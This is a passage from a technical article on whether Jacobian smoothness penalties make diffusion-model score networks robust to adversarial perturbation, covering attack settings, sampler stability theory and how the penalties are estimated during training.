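# Smoothness penalties on score networks as a defence against adversarial perturbation

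## What is a score network, and how can a diffusion model be attacked?

A diffusion model generates new images, sounds or other data that resemble its training examples. Stable Diffusion and many other image generators and editors are diffusion models. The model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a neural network called the score network computes the direction in which to adjust the data.

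Neural networks, including score networks, can react strongly to tiny changes in their input. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to do as much damage as possible. One proposed defence is to add a smoothness penalty to the training loss. This term grows with the network's sensitivity to its input. Whether such a penalty can make a diffusion model hard to disturb depends on what exactly it makes smooth and where an attacker interferes.

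### Noise, the score and the training loss

Training starts by damaging the data. The training program takes a clean image $x$, which is a list of $D$ pixel values, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with variance one in every pixel, and forms

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sigma\epsilon .$$

The noise level $\sigma$ determines how degraded the picture is, from slightly grainy when $\sigma$ is small to unrecognisable when it is large. Each level has its own distribution of noisy images, $p_\sigma$, which is a blurred version of the data distribution. The score is the gradient of the log-density of $p_\sigma$, written $\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$. It has one entry per pixel value and gives the direction in which a small change to the image would raise its probability fastest.

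Nobody can compute this gradient directly for real images, because nobody has a usable formula for $p_\sigma$. Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent proposed in 2011, gets round the problem. The training program drew the noise itself, so it knows which clean image lies behind each noisy one, and for a known clean image the score has a simple form: $(x-\tilde{x})/\sigma^2$, which equals $-\epsilon/\sigma$. The network $s_\theta$ learns to predict that quantity from the noisy image alone. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write the loss at one noise level as

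$$L(\theta;\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon}\left\| s_\theta(x+\sigma\epsilon;\sigma) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \right\|^2 ,$$

where the average runs over training images and noise draws.

Any single target $-\epsilon/\sigma$ is a poor estimate of the score, since many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. But a network minimises squared error by predicting the average target, and the average over all the clean images that could have produced $\tilde{x}$ is exactly the score of $p_\sigma$. Lai and colleagues show that the loss above differs from the squared distance to the true score only by a constant that does not depend on the network.

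Developers train one network on a range of noise levels, with $\sigma$ as a second input, because a single level is not enough. With little noise, the sampler has trouble crossing the empty regions between clusters of data, and with a lot of noise, the network captures only coarse structure. Developers also have to decide how much each level counts, because the targets grow as the noise shrinks, and at $\sigma=0.01$ they are a hundred times larger than at $\sigma=1$. In *An Analysis of Regularization and Fokker–Planck Residuals in Diffusion Models*, Niemann, Martínez Muñoz and Suárez Gonzalez (2026) put every level on the same scale by multiplying the error by $\sigma$, to keep training numerically stable.

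To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise at the highest noise level and works down. At each step it evaluates the network, moves the image a little way along the score, and often adds some fresh noise. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a standard early recipe, commonly takes 1,000 steps. A sampler can instead follow the probability-flow ordinary differential equation, which turns noise into an image along a smooth, deterministic path. The same equation lets the user compute how probable a given image is under the model.

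### One network in three forms

Many models shrink the image slightly as they add noise, so that the noisy state at step $t$ is $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$, with $x_0$ the clean image. A developer can have the network output the score $s$, an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise (the noise prediction), or an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean image (the denoiser). Simple arithmetic converts one into another:

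$$\hat\epsilon = -\sigma_t\, s(x_t,t), \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\, s(x_t,t)}{\alpha_t} .$$

The second of these is Tweedie's formula. The average of all clean images that could have produced a given noisy image equals the noisy image plus $\sigma_t^2$ times the score, with the sum divided by $\alpha_t$. Lai and colleagues show that the training losses for the three forms are also the same, up to a weight that depends only on the noise level.

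For example, suppose an image has one pixel, whose clean value follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the noise level is 1 and $\alpha_t=1$. The noisy value then has variance 2. At a noisy value of 2, the score is $-2/2=-1$, the denoiser's estimate of the clean value is $2-1=1$, and the noise prediction is 1. The clean estimate and the predicted noise add up to the noisy value of 2.

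### Measuring sensitivity

The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For example, the Jacobian of $f(x_1,x_2)=(3x_1,\,4x_2)$ has 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, which is 4 here. An input change of length 0.1 along the second coordinate moves the output by 0.4, and no other input change of that length moves it further. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ here.

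The spectral norm describes the worst direction, which is the one an attacker looks for, while the Frobenius norm describes the average effect of random noise. A change of length 0.1 in a random direction moves the toy function's output by a root-mean-square distance of $0.1\times 5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35, which is close to the worst case of 0.4. The gap can be much larger when there are more than two inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if a network is steep in only one of those 3,072 directions, the worst change moves the output about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same length, so testing with random noise can miss the weakness almost entirely.

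The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that it allows, either over some region or everywhere. It gives the bound on which the whole defence rests:

$$\| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \| \le L\,\|\delta\| .$$

For the toy function, $L$ is 4. For a curved function on a convex region, $L$ is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in that region. A penalty that measures the Jacobian at training points lowers the norm at those points but does not guarantee a small norm between them. The bound given by $L$ also covers only one evaluation of the network, whereas sampling uses hundreds in sequence, and a disturbance may shrink or grow along the way.

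There is a further catch, which is easy to overlook: the three forms of the network do not have the same sensitivity. Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Estimation of Topological Dimension with Harmonic Score Maps*, point out that the score of a Gaussian is a linear map whose Jacobian is minus the inverse covariance. In a direction where clean data have variance $\tau^2$, the score of the noisy data thus has slope $-1/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, and the conversion formulas give the other two slopes. At a noise level of 0.1, again with $\alpha_t=1$, the values are:

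| Output of the network | Slope where the data vary (variance 1) | Slope where the data do not vary |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.99 | −100 |
| Noise prediction | 0.099 | 10 |
| Denoiser | 0.99 | 0 |

Natural images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and hardly at all in most others, such as static in individual pixels. In these low-variation directions, the denoiser's output barely changes with its input, and the score changes fastest. Penalising the score's Jacobian would therefore constrain different behaviour from penalising the denoiser's Jacobian, so "a smoother network" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies which output should be smooth.

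Some of the steepness is also correct. A second-order version of Tweedie's formula, which Lai and colleagues give, links the score's Jacobian to the remaining uncertainty about the clean image:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid \tilde{x}] = \sigma^2 I + \sigma^4\, \nabla^2 \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2\log p_\sigma$ is the Jacobian of the true score. The right-hand side is $\sigma^2$ times the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser, so that denoiser has to be sensitive wherever the noisy image leaves the clean one uncertain. Because a variance cannot be negative, the formula also implies that no slope of a true score can fall below $-1/\sigma^2$. Niemann and colleagues measured how each pixel's score responds to a change in that same pixel, using a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After multiplying these slopes by $\sigma^2$, they found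 most values near −1, as expected, and some below −10. Those outliers must come from errors in the network or from noise in the estimate. If they are errors, a defence could remove that sensitivity without reducing accuracy.

### How attackers search, and how to score the damage

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find an adversarial perturbation. The attacker picks a measure of damage $J$ and a size limit, then repeats two moves: nudge the perturbation in the direction that increases $J$, and pull it back inside the limit if it has grown too large. In its common form one step reads

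$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta))\big),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. The limit may cap the change in each pixel or the length of the whole perturbation. PGD needs gradients, so it normally requires white-box access, meaning the network's weights and the freedom to run calculations on them.

A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step is harder to attack, because a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over several noise draws before each update to the perturbation, a method called expectation over transformation. An evaluation that omits this averaging can overstate a model's robustness. In adversarial training, the defender uses the same search, attacking the current network at each training step and then updating its weights on the perturbed inputs.

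The experiments repeatedly use two measures of damage. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, usually generated and real ones. A pretrained classifier turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the mean and covariance of those features. A lower FID means the sets are closer. Bits per dimension measures how probable a given image is under the model. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the image's likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, which is the average number of bits needed to encode one value, and lower is again better. Because FID evaluates the images a model generates, while bits per dimension evaluates the likelihood it assigns to images it is given, a gain on one is not evidence of a gain on the other.

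### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can tamper with the intermediate states of sampling, an input whose likelihood the model evaluates, an image supplied for editing, a conditioning input such as a prompt, or the training data. The access required and what counts as damage differ greatly between these attacks.

An attack on the intermediate states, the noisy images $x_t$ that pass through the score network during generation, tests the network's own sensitivity most directly. *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack. At each attacked step, the algorithm looks for a perturbation that moves the model's next prediction as far as possible while keeping each pixel's change within the standard deviation of that step's noise. The strongest versions use 20 rounds of PGD and average gradients over five noise draws. Damage is measured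 as a rise in FID. With plain PGD, an ordinary DDPM trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, reached an FID of 55.7 when the attack hit 250 of the 1,000 steps and 248.1 when it hit all of them. The attacker needs the weights and control of the sampling loop while it runs. Anyone with that much control could replace the finished picture, and Briglia and colleagues offer the attack as an analytical tool rather than a practical threat.

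Attacking likelihood scoring takes less interference, because the attacker only changes an ordinary image before the model rates it. The attack succeeds if a change too small to matter makes the image look far less probable. Yeats and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by passing gradients back through the entire probability-flow equation. This requires the full weights and is slow. A 20-step attack processed roughly six images per hour on each graphics processor, and they attacked only 100 images. Without any smoothness penalty, their model averaged 3.288 bits per dimension on clean images. Random noise of length 0.8 raised that to 4.834, and PGD perturbations of the same length raised it to 5.282. Most of the increase therefore came from adding noise at all, and optimizing its direction added only about 0.45 bits per dimension.

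The attack closest to everyday use perturbs images that people supply for editing, and the attacker is often the owner of a photograph who wants to stop strangers from altering it. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) add an imperceptible perturbation to a photo before its owner posts it, so that Stable Diffusion's edits look unrealistic. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means that a separate encoder first compresses the image and diffusion runs on the compressed code. One version of their method attacks only the encoder, which lies outside the score network. The other steers the whole process towards a chosen bad image and needs gradients through the repeated denoising steps. These gradients did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte processor, so they used only a few steps. *DiffusionGuard* (2024) describes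 another option, which is to choose the perturbation that maximises the model's own training loss at individual denoising steps.

Damage here means a failed edit. Over 60 edits, Salman and colleagues measured the FID between edits of protected photos and edits of the originals. The FID was 82.57 for harmless random noise, 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the attack on the whole process. FID runs high on so few images, so the differences are more informative than the levels. Newer editors remain vulnerable, as Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Copying As Defense*. They cut the average edit success of editors such as Flux Kontext from 81.4% to 24.0%, largely by making the model copy its input instead of changing it. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that these perturbations do not carry over from one diffusion model to another, so the photo's owner has to guess which editor a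 stranger will use. A smoothness penalty that worked here would help the stranger edit the photo by defeating the owner's protection.

Conditioning inputs, such as text prompts and control images, specify what the model should generate. A control image might be a sketch of the outlines that the picture should follow. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, observe that an attacker who cannot change a model's parameters can still craft inputs that make it produce sensitive content that the developer meant to prevent. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) demonstrates a more elaborate attack, which begins during training, on ControlNet, an add-on that steers an existing diffusion model with a control image. A small number of poisoned training pairs plant a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the control input. The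 attacker must be able to tamper with the training set and later present the trigger. The condition reaches the network separately from the noisy image $x_t$, so a penalty on sensitivity to $x_t$ does not limit how strongly the network reacts to the condition.

An attacker can poison the training data without any access to the finished model. Developers gather images from open sources on a huge scale, so the attacker only has to place bad examples where developers will collect them. *Nightshade* (2023) reports a success rate of 70–80% with 50 poisoned samples aimed at a single concept, and more than 84% with 200. An attack counted as successful if a prompt for the targeted concept produced pictures of a different one, as judged by an image classifier or by human inspection. Truong and colleagues also describe an attacker who publishes a tampered model on an open platform and waits for others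 to download it. In both cases the harm is in the weights before anyone runs the model, and it does not depend on the network overreacting to a small change in its input.

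## Why might a smoother score network be harder to disturb?

If an attacker nudges the noisy image once during sampling, whether the final image changes depends on how the remaining steps affect the nudge. Deterministic sampling is the simplest case because the nudge is the only difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

### How a disturbance shrinks or grows

When $\alpha_t=1$, the probability-flow equation is

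$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = -\sigma\, s(x,\sigma),$$

and the sampler follows it from a high noise level down to almost zero. Take two runs on a one-pixel image whose states differ by a small amount $\delta$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$-\frac{d\delta}{d\sigma} = \sigma\, s'(x,\sigma)\,\delta ,$$

where $s'$ is the slope of the score and the minus sign is there because $\sigma$ falls during sampling. The disturbance grows at a rate of $\sigma$ times the slope, so a negative slope shrinks it and a positive slope enlarges it. Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, obtains the same equation with $\sigma^2/2$ as the measure of time. In a full-size image the Jacobian replaces the slope, and a disturbance can shrink in some directions while it grows in others.

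With Gaussian data, disturbances only ever shrink. If the clean values have variance $v$, the slope is $-1/(v+\sigma^2)$ everywhere, and solving the equation from $\sigma_{\max}$ down to zero multiplies a disturbance by

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{v+\sigma_{\max}^2}} .$$

For $v=1$ and $\sigma_{\max}=80$ this is about 0.0125. A nudge of length 1 to the starting noise moves the output by about an eightieth.

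A later nudge has less time to fade. In a direction where the data vary a lot, the remaining steps multiply a nudge at $\sigma=1$ by 0.71 and one at $\sigma=0.1$ by 0.995. In a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the same nudge at $\sigma=0.1$ shrinks to a tenth of its size. The sampler therefore removes added static but leaves a small change in overall brightness alone, because the slightly brighter picture is about as probable as the original.

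### Between two modes

Now let the data consist of two equally likely points, at +1 and −1. Sarkar's formula for the slope becomes

$$s'(x,\sigma) = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the function sech equals 1 at zero and falls quickly towards 0 on either side. At $\sigma=0.5$ the slope is about −4 at a data point and +12 midway between the two. The table follows the same example as the noise falls. Its last column gives the chance that a noisy training sample lands where the slope is positive.

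| Noise level | Slope at a data point | Slope midway | Where the slope is positive | Share of noisy samples there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | 0 | nowhere | 0 |
| 0.5 | −4.0 | +12 | within 0.33 of the midpoint | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | −11 | +112 | within 0.17 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | −25 | +600 | within 0.09 | 0.0003% |

Above a noise level of 1, the two blurred points merge into a single hump and every disturbance shrinks. Below it, disturbances grow in a zone around the midpoint, and as sampling goes on the growth becomes steeper and the zone narrower. For a run that stays exactly midway, Sarkar gives the total growth from $\sigma=1$ as 2.2-fold by $\sigma=0.5$ and about 33,000-fold by $\sigma=0.2$. Those factors hold only while the disturbance is tiny, because the two finished outputs cannot be more than 2 apart. Because of this growth, a tiny nudge near the midpoint decides which of the two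 points comes out.

The network needs this steepness to match the data. A sampler that turns a continuous range of starting noise into two separate outputs must switch between them somewhere, and near the switch a tiny change in the noise can change which output it produces. A sampler without a steep zone would also produce outputs between the two points, which are not in the data.

The effect also extends beyond isolated points. Sarkar proves that the slope gains a positive term $\kappa^2/4$ across the boundary where a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two parts of a dataset. Here $\kappa$ is the rate at which the log-odds between the two parts change across the boundary. In the example at $\sigma=0.5$, $\kappa$ is 8, so the term adds 16 and changes the background slope from −4 to +12.

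### The exponential bound and its weakness

The usual argument for smoothness does not look at signs at all. Let $L(\sigma)$ be the Lipschitz constant of the score at noise level $\sigma$. No disturbance can then grow faster than $\sigma L(\sigma)$ times its own length, and Grönwall's inequality, which converts a limit on a growth rate into a limit on total growth, gives

$$\|\delta_{\text{end}}\| \le \|\delta_{\text{start}}\|\,\exp\!\left(\int_{\sigma_{\min}}^{\sigma_{\max}} \sigma L(\sigma)\,d\sigma\right).$$

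A smaller Lipschitz constant gives a smaller exponent, which is the basic argument for a smoothness penalty. The argument holds for any network, however badly trained.

The bound is nearly always too large to be useful, because it treats every slope as if it pushed the two runs apart. In the Gaussian example above, it allows a disturbance to grow 80-fold, when the disturbance actually shrinks 80-fold.

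The gap is much larger for less convenient data. For data within a distance $R$ of the origin, *Wasserstein Convergence of ODE-Based Samplers in Decentralized Diffusion Model* (2026) gives a Lipschitz constant for the true score of at most $1/\sigma^2 + R^2/\sigma^4$ when $\alpha_t=1$. Setting $R=1$ in the integral and sampling from $\sigma=80$ to $\sigma=0.1$ gives a permitted growth factor of about $4\times10^{24}$. A penalty that halved the Lipschitz constant at every noise level would reduce this to its square root, about $2\times10^{12}$, which is still too large for the bound to be informative.

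Cont (2026), in *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, derives a bound of this kind for the gap between sampling with the exact score and sampling with a learned one. Its exponential factor blows up as the sampler approaches the data, which Cont thinks is why the last steps are the delicate ones. Cont also proves a second bound that avoids this factor and needs much weaker smoothness, but its guaranteed error falls only logarithmically as the learned score improves. Cont concludes that neither bound is quantitatively useful at realistic error levels.

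### Keeping the sign

A one-sided Lipschitz condition is a better tool, because it limits only the growth. It requires a number $\ell(\sigma)$ such that, for all states $x$ and $y$,

$$\langle x-y,\; s(x,\sigma)-s(y,\sigma)\rangle \le \ell(\sigma)\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

The left-hand side is positive when the score pushes the two states apart and negative when it draws them together, so $\ell$ can be negative. The same exponential bound holds with $\ell$ in place of $L$. For Gaussian data, $\ell$ is $-1/(v+\sigma^2)$ and the bound equals the true factor, 0.0125. For the two points at $\sigma=0.5$, $\ell$ is +12 because the condition must also cover pairs of states near the midpoint.

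$\ell$ is the largest eigenvalue of the true score's Jacobian, and $L$ is the largest in absolute value. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) shows that for any data density that vanishes outside a bounded region, $L$ grows at least as fast as a constant over $\sigma^2$, so the integral in the ordinary bound diverges as $\sigma$ goes to zero. It also shows that if the density is log-concave apart from a moderately rough perturbation, $\ell$ grows more slowly and its integral stays finite. Deterministic sampling with the exact score is then Lipschitz from start to finish, meaning that the output moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the starting noise. The theorem does not cover the two isolated points, because they have no density, and no continuous map could produce them.

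### What a norm penalty flattens

Yeats and colleagues add a smoothness penalty to the training loss, the squared spectral norm of the score's Jacobian. It depends on how steep a slope is but not on its sign, so it flattens both the steep slopes towards the data, which erase disturbances during generation, and the steep slopes between modes, which amplify them.

Flattening the helpful slopes has a price. If a penalty halved the slope in the Gaussian example at every noise level, the sampler would multiply a disturbance of the starting noise by 0.11 instead of 0.0125, and about nine times as much of it would reach the output. (The model would also generate the wrong distribution.)

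The training program evaluates this penalty at noisy training samples, which makes the imbalance worse. At $\sigma=0.2$ in the two-point example, the slope midway between the points is 24 times as steep as at a data point. But only about three samples in a million land where the slope is positive, and these contribute less than 0.2% of the average penalty. The penalty therefore acts almost entirely on negative slopes, which were already erasing disturbances.

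Penalising the denoiser instead would change where the penalty acts. The denoiser's slope is $1+\sigma^2 s'$. At $\sigma=0.2$ this is almost 0 at the data points and 25 midway between them, so its size is a fair guide to how strongly the sampler amplifies perturbations. However, samples from the midpoint would be just as rare, and the penalty would also act on every direction in which the data really vary, where the denoiser's slope is close to 1.

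A defender should want to remove one kind of negative slope, the kind much steeper than the true score's can be. Real samplers take finite steps, and the simplest sampler steps in a straight line from $\sigma$ to $\sigma-h$, which multiplies a disturbance by $1+h\sigma s'$. The true score's slope never falls below $-1/\sigma^2$, so it cannot make this factor negative. If a network's slope were $-10/\sigma^2$, any step that removed more than a fifth of the noise level would enlarge the disturbance and reverse its sign. A sampler that goes from $\sigma=80$ to $\sigma=0.01$ in 20 steps of equal ratio removes 36% of the noise level at each step, which gives a factor of −2.6. Niemann and colleagues measured outlying slopes of the size assumed here, so if those slopes are real errors, removing them would also make few-step sampling more stable.

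For attacks on likelihood scoring, the two kinds of slope swap roles. The model runs the probability-flow equation from the image up to pure noise, and steep negative slopes enlarge a disturbance. In a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01, a change of 0.1 grows 8,000-fold to 800 by $\sigma=80$. That is ten standard deviations of the starting noise, so the model assigns the image a very low likelihood. A norm penalty flattens these steep negative slopes most. Yeats and colleagues designed their penalty against likelihood attacks, and the argument for it is much more direct there than for generation.

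### Random noise during sampling

A stochastic sampler such as DDPM follows the score more strongly than the deterministic sampler and adds fresh noise to compensate. In its standard continuous form, the score term is exactly twice as large. If two runs receive the same noise, it cancels in their difference, and the disturbance grows or shrinks at twice the deterministic rate. The factor by which the disturbance is multiplied is therefore squared. In the Gaussian example, it falls from 0.0125 to about 0.00016. The growth factor between modes is also squared for as long as a run stays at the midpoint, but the noise soon moves it away.

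When the noise draws differ, the two finished images differ anyway, so only a comparison of whole distributions makes sense. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) offers a widely used explanation of why noise helps. It splits stochastic sampling into the deterministic flow and a process that keeps removing old noise and adding new noise. The second process corrects errors from earlier steps by pulling the samples back towards the correct distribution for the current noise level, but approximating it in finite steps introduces other errors.

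*Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (2023) shows that adding noise shrinks the error inherited from earlier steps, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the generated and true distributions give to any event. The guaranteed reduction can be very slight, because it weakens exponentially with the squared ratio between the start and end times of the noisy stretch. *Exploring the Optimal Choice for Generative Processes in Diffusion Models* (2023) adds that more noise can either shrink or magnify the effect of an error in the score, depending on when the error occurs. This makes the final steps attractive to an attacker, since little or no fresh noise follows them.

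### Guarantees for the whole model

Theorists have turned these growth rates into bounds on the output of a complete diffusion model. They usually measure error by the 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$, the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move the samples of one distribution to obtain the other. A result in Stéphanovitch's 2025 paper comes closest to describing an attack. It compares two samplers that start from the same distribution and use the same noise, one with drift $a$ and one with an altered drift $\bar a$, where the drift is the direction and speed in which a sampler moves the image. After a time $t$,

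$$W_2^2 \le t\int_0^t e^{2\int_r^t \ell_u\,du}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|a_r-\bar a_r\|^2\,dr ,$$

where $\ell_u$ is the one-sided constant of $a$ at time $u$ and the average runs over the states of the altered sampler.

Suppose an attacker shifts the network's input by at most $\eta$ at each step and the sampler otherwise proceeds as usual. The score then changes by at most $L\eta$, whatever the sign of the slope, so the ordinary Lipschitz constant $L$ limits the error added at each step. The one-sided constant determines how much later steps amplify that error. Lowering the norm of the Jacobian therefore helps somewhat even during generation, because it reduces the error added at each step. A guarantee would require upper bounds on both constants for the trained network that hold at every state the sampler could reach. A penalty lowers an average over training samples, so it provides neither bound.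 Stéphanovitch's bounds on the eigenvalues apply to the true score, and Cont points out that the ordinary training loss does not control the derivatives of the learned one. Cont suggests controlling them separately, for example by constraining the trace of the Jacobian, which, unlike a norm, keeps the sign.

Most other guarantees concern accuracy without an attacker. *Score-based Generative Modeling Secretly Minimizes the Wasserstein Distance* (Kwon, Fan and Lee) proves, under a one-sided Lipschitz assumption, that the distance between generated and real data is at most the square root of the training objective, up to constants. *The probability flow ODE is provably fast* (2023) assumes that both the true score and the learned score are Lipschitz. Earlier proofs for the stochastic DDPM sampler did not need the assumption on the learned score, which suggests that the network's smoothness matters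 more when the sampler adds no noise to correct errors.

The shape of the data distribution also matters. *Convergence Analysis for General Probability Flow ODEs of Diffusion Models* (2024) requires a strongly log-concave density, which has a single peak, because deterministic sampling may otherwise fail to bring distributions closer together. Kremling, Iafrate and colleagues (2025), in *Non-asymptotic error bounds for probability flow ODEs under weak log-concavity*, relax this enough to allow mixtures of Gaussians, but still assume a Lipschitz score. Stéphanovitch (2026) gives the sharpest of these results in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*. For a broad class of densities, the error after $N$ sampling steps in $d$ dimensions is of order $\sqrt d/N$, up to logarithmic factors, plus the accumulated error of the learned score. Unlike the crude exponential bound,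 this result has constants that do not grow exponentially as the data spread over a wider region.

Bonis, Pham Ngoc and Tran (2026), in *Optimal score function estimation via derivative constraints*, give the most direct theoretical support for a penalty, though for a purpose other than adversarial defence. They prove that a score estimator with suitably limited input derivatives learns from a finite training set at close to the best possible rate instead of overfitting. The limit is proportional to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time since noising began, so the estimator may be much steeper at low noise. They concede that the limit would be hard to guarantee in practice and suggest encouraging it with a penalty term. Given their theorem, a penalty that allows steep slopes at low noise would be preferable to one that requires the same smoothness at every noise level.

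Most of these theorems, including both of Stéphanovitch's, measure the error of the score as an average over the states that a sampler visits, which an adversary can exploit. Cont shows that a network can be very accurate on average and still be poor where noisy images are improbable, and that the factor needed to convert one kind of accuracy into the other grows exponentially as the noise falls. In the two-point example at $\sigma=0.2$, ordinary sampling almost never reaches the region around the midpoint, but an attacker who controls the intermediate states can put the sampler there.

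## How is a smoothness penalty computed during training?

For a small function, a penalty on the Jacobian is easy to compute. The training program fills in the matrix, takes its norm and adds the result to the loss. Image models are too large for this method. A denoiser for colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,145,728 inputs and as many outputs. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) calculate in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* that its Jacobian at a single image would occupy nearly 40 terabytes. Even for 32-by-32 colour images, filling in the matrix would take 3,072 backward passes, one for each output, for every image at every training step.

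However, the program can multiply the Jacobian by a vector without forming the matrix. Automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, computes both $Jv$, the rate at which the output changes along an input direction $v$, and $J^\top u$, the gradient of the output's component along $u$. Each product takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Practical penalties use a few of these products, or approximations to them.

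Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has the Jacobian $J=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, so it triples changes in the first input and leaves changes in the second alone. The Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm is $9+1=10$ and its spectral norm is 3.

### Random probes for the Frobenius norm

Hutchinson's estimator gives the Frobenius norm from random vectors. The program draws a probe $v$ whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes $\|Jv\|^2$. On average this is

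$$\mathbb{E}\|Jv\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[v^\top J^\top J v\big] = \mathrm{tr}(J^\top J) = \|J\|_F^2 ,$$

because the products of different entries of $v$ average to zero and the squares average to one. In the example, $\|Jv\|^2 = 9v_1^2+v_2^2$, which averages 10. If every entry of the probe is +1 or −1, each draw gives exactly 10, but only because this Jacobian is diagonal. After a 45-degree rotation of the input axes, the same probes return either 18 or 2, and the answer is 10 only on average.

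The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of probes, as *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) notes, but many training programs use just one per step. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026), which applies the penalty to neural networks that simulate fluids, gives the usual justification that the probe changes at every step and the optimiser's momentum averages the errors over thousands of steps. Experiments on classifiers support this. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports no loss of accuracy from using a random projection instead of the full norm. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), one or three projections gave almost the same results as the exact penalty for a small network trained on MNIST.

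An MNIST classifier has only ten outputs, though. For an image-sized output, the precision of the estimate depends on how evenly the steepness is spread over the directions. One Gaussian probe typically estimates the squared norm to within about 2.5% if all 3,072 directions are equally steep, but the typical error is larger than the squared norm itself if one direction accounts for all the steepness. At low noise, most of the score's slopes are near $-1/\sigma^2$, which is close to the even case, so one probe is usually enough.

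Niemann and colleagues penalise the score's Jacobian with a single Gaussian probe, which they multiply from the output side as $v^\top J$. This gives the same average as multiplying from the input side. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) uses a single probe of random signs from the input side, and *Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Flow Matching* (2025) applies the estimator to the velocity field of a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model. In each case the program also has to differentiate the estimate with respect to the network's weights, and taking this derivative of a derivative adds time and memory.

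### Power iteration for the spectral norm

The squared Frobenius norm sums the squared slopes in all directions, so one dangerously steep direction can have little effect on the total. Suppose 3,071 directions have slope 1 and one has slope 3. The squared norm is 3,080, and flattening the steep direction to 1 would lower it by only 0.26%. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* treats a Frobenius penalty as equivalent to a penalty on the Lipschitz constant because the Frobenius and spectral norms bound each other. With 3,072 inputs, however, the two norms can differ by a factor of up to 55.

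Power iteration looks for the steepest direction itself. It starts from any vector and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{J^\top J v}{\|J^\top J v\|} ,$$

which magnifies the steepest component more than the others at every round. The length of $Jv$ is the estimate of the spectral norm. Starting from $(1,1)$ in the example:

| Rounds completed | Direction of $v$ | Estimate $\lVert Jv\rVert/\lVert v\rVert$ |
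|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (9, 1) | 2.98 |
| 2 | (81, 1) | 3.00 |

The estimate never exceeds the true norm, but after a few rounds it can still fall well below it if the steepest direction is only moderately steeper than thousands of others. A few rounds reliably find a direction that is much steeper than the rest. In the case with 3,071 slopes of 1 and one slope of 3, a typical random start gives 1.00, and the next three rounds give 1.10, 2.54 and 2.99. If the steepest slope were 1.2 instead of 3, five rounds would still return about 1.00.

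Yeats and colleagues run five rounds of power iteration at every training step, starting from a fresh Gaussian vector. They multiply by $J^\top$ using backpropagation and by $J$ using a numerical difference between two network outputs. The program then shifts the input slightly along the direction it has found and penalises the squared change in the output. They add $n\gamma\|J_s\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $J_s$ is the score's Jacobian and $\gamma$ sets the strength. When many directions are equally steep, as they are for a score at low noise, the random start makes the penalty act on a different mixture of them each time, which spreads the penalty evenly.

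In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) use a variant that takes less compute. It multiplies by $J$ alone, with no backward passes, which works because an ideal denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric. It converges more slowly, and in the example it gives 2.24, 2.86 and 2.98. They use it to analyse finished models and consider it too slow to run at every training step. Yeats and colleagues accepted that slowdown when training on small images. By a rough count of passes, five rounds make a training step take about five times as much compute.

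### Finite differences and the nuclear norm

The numerical difference mentioned above is

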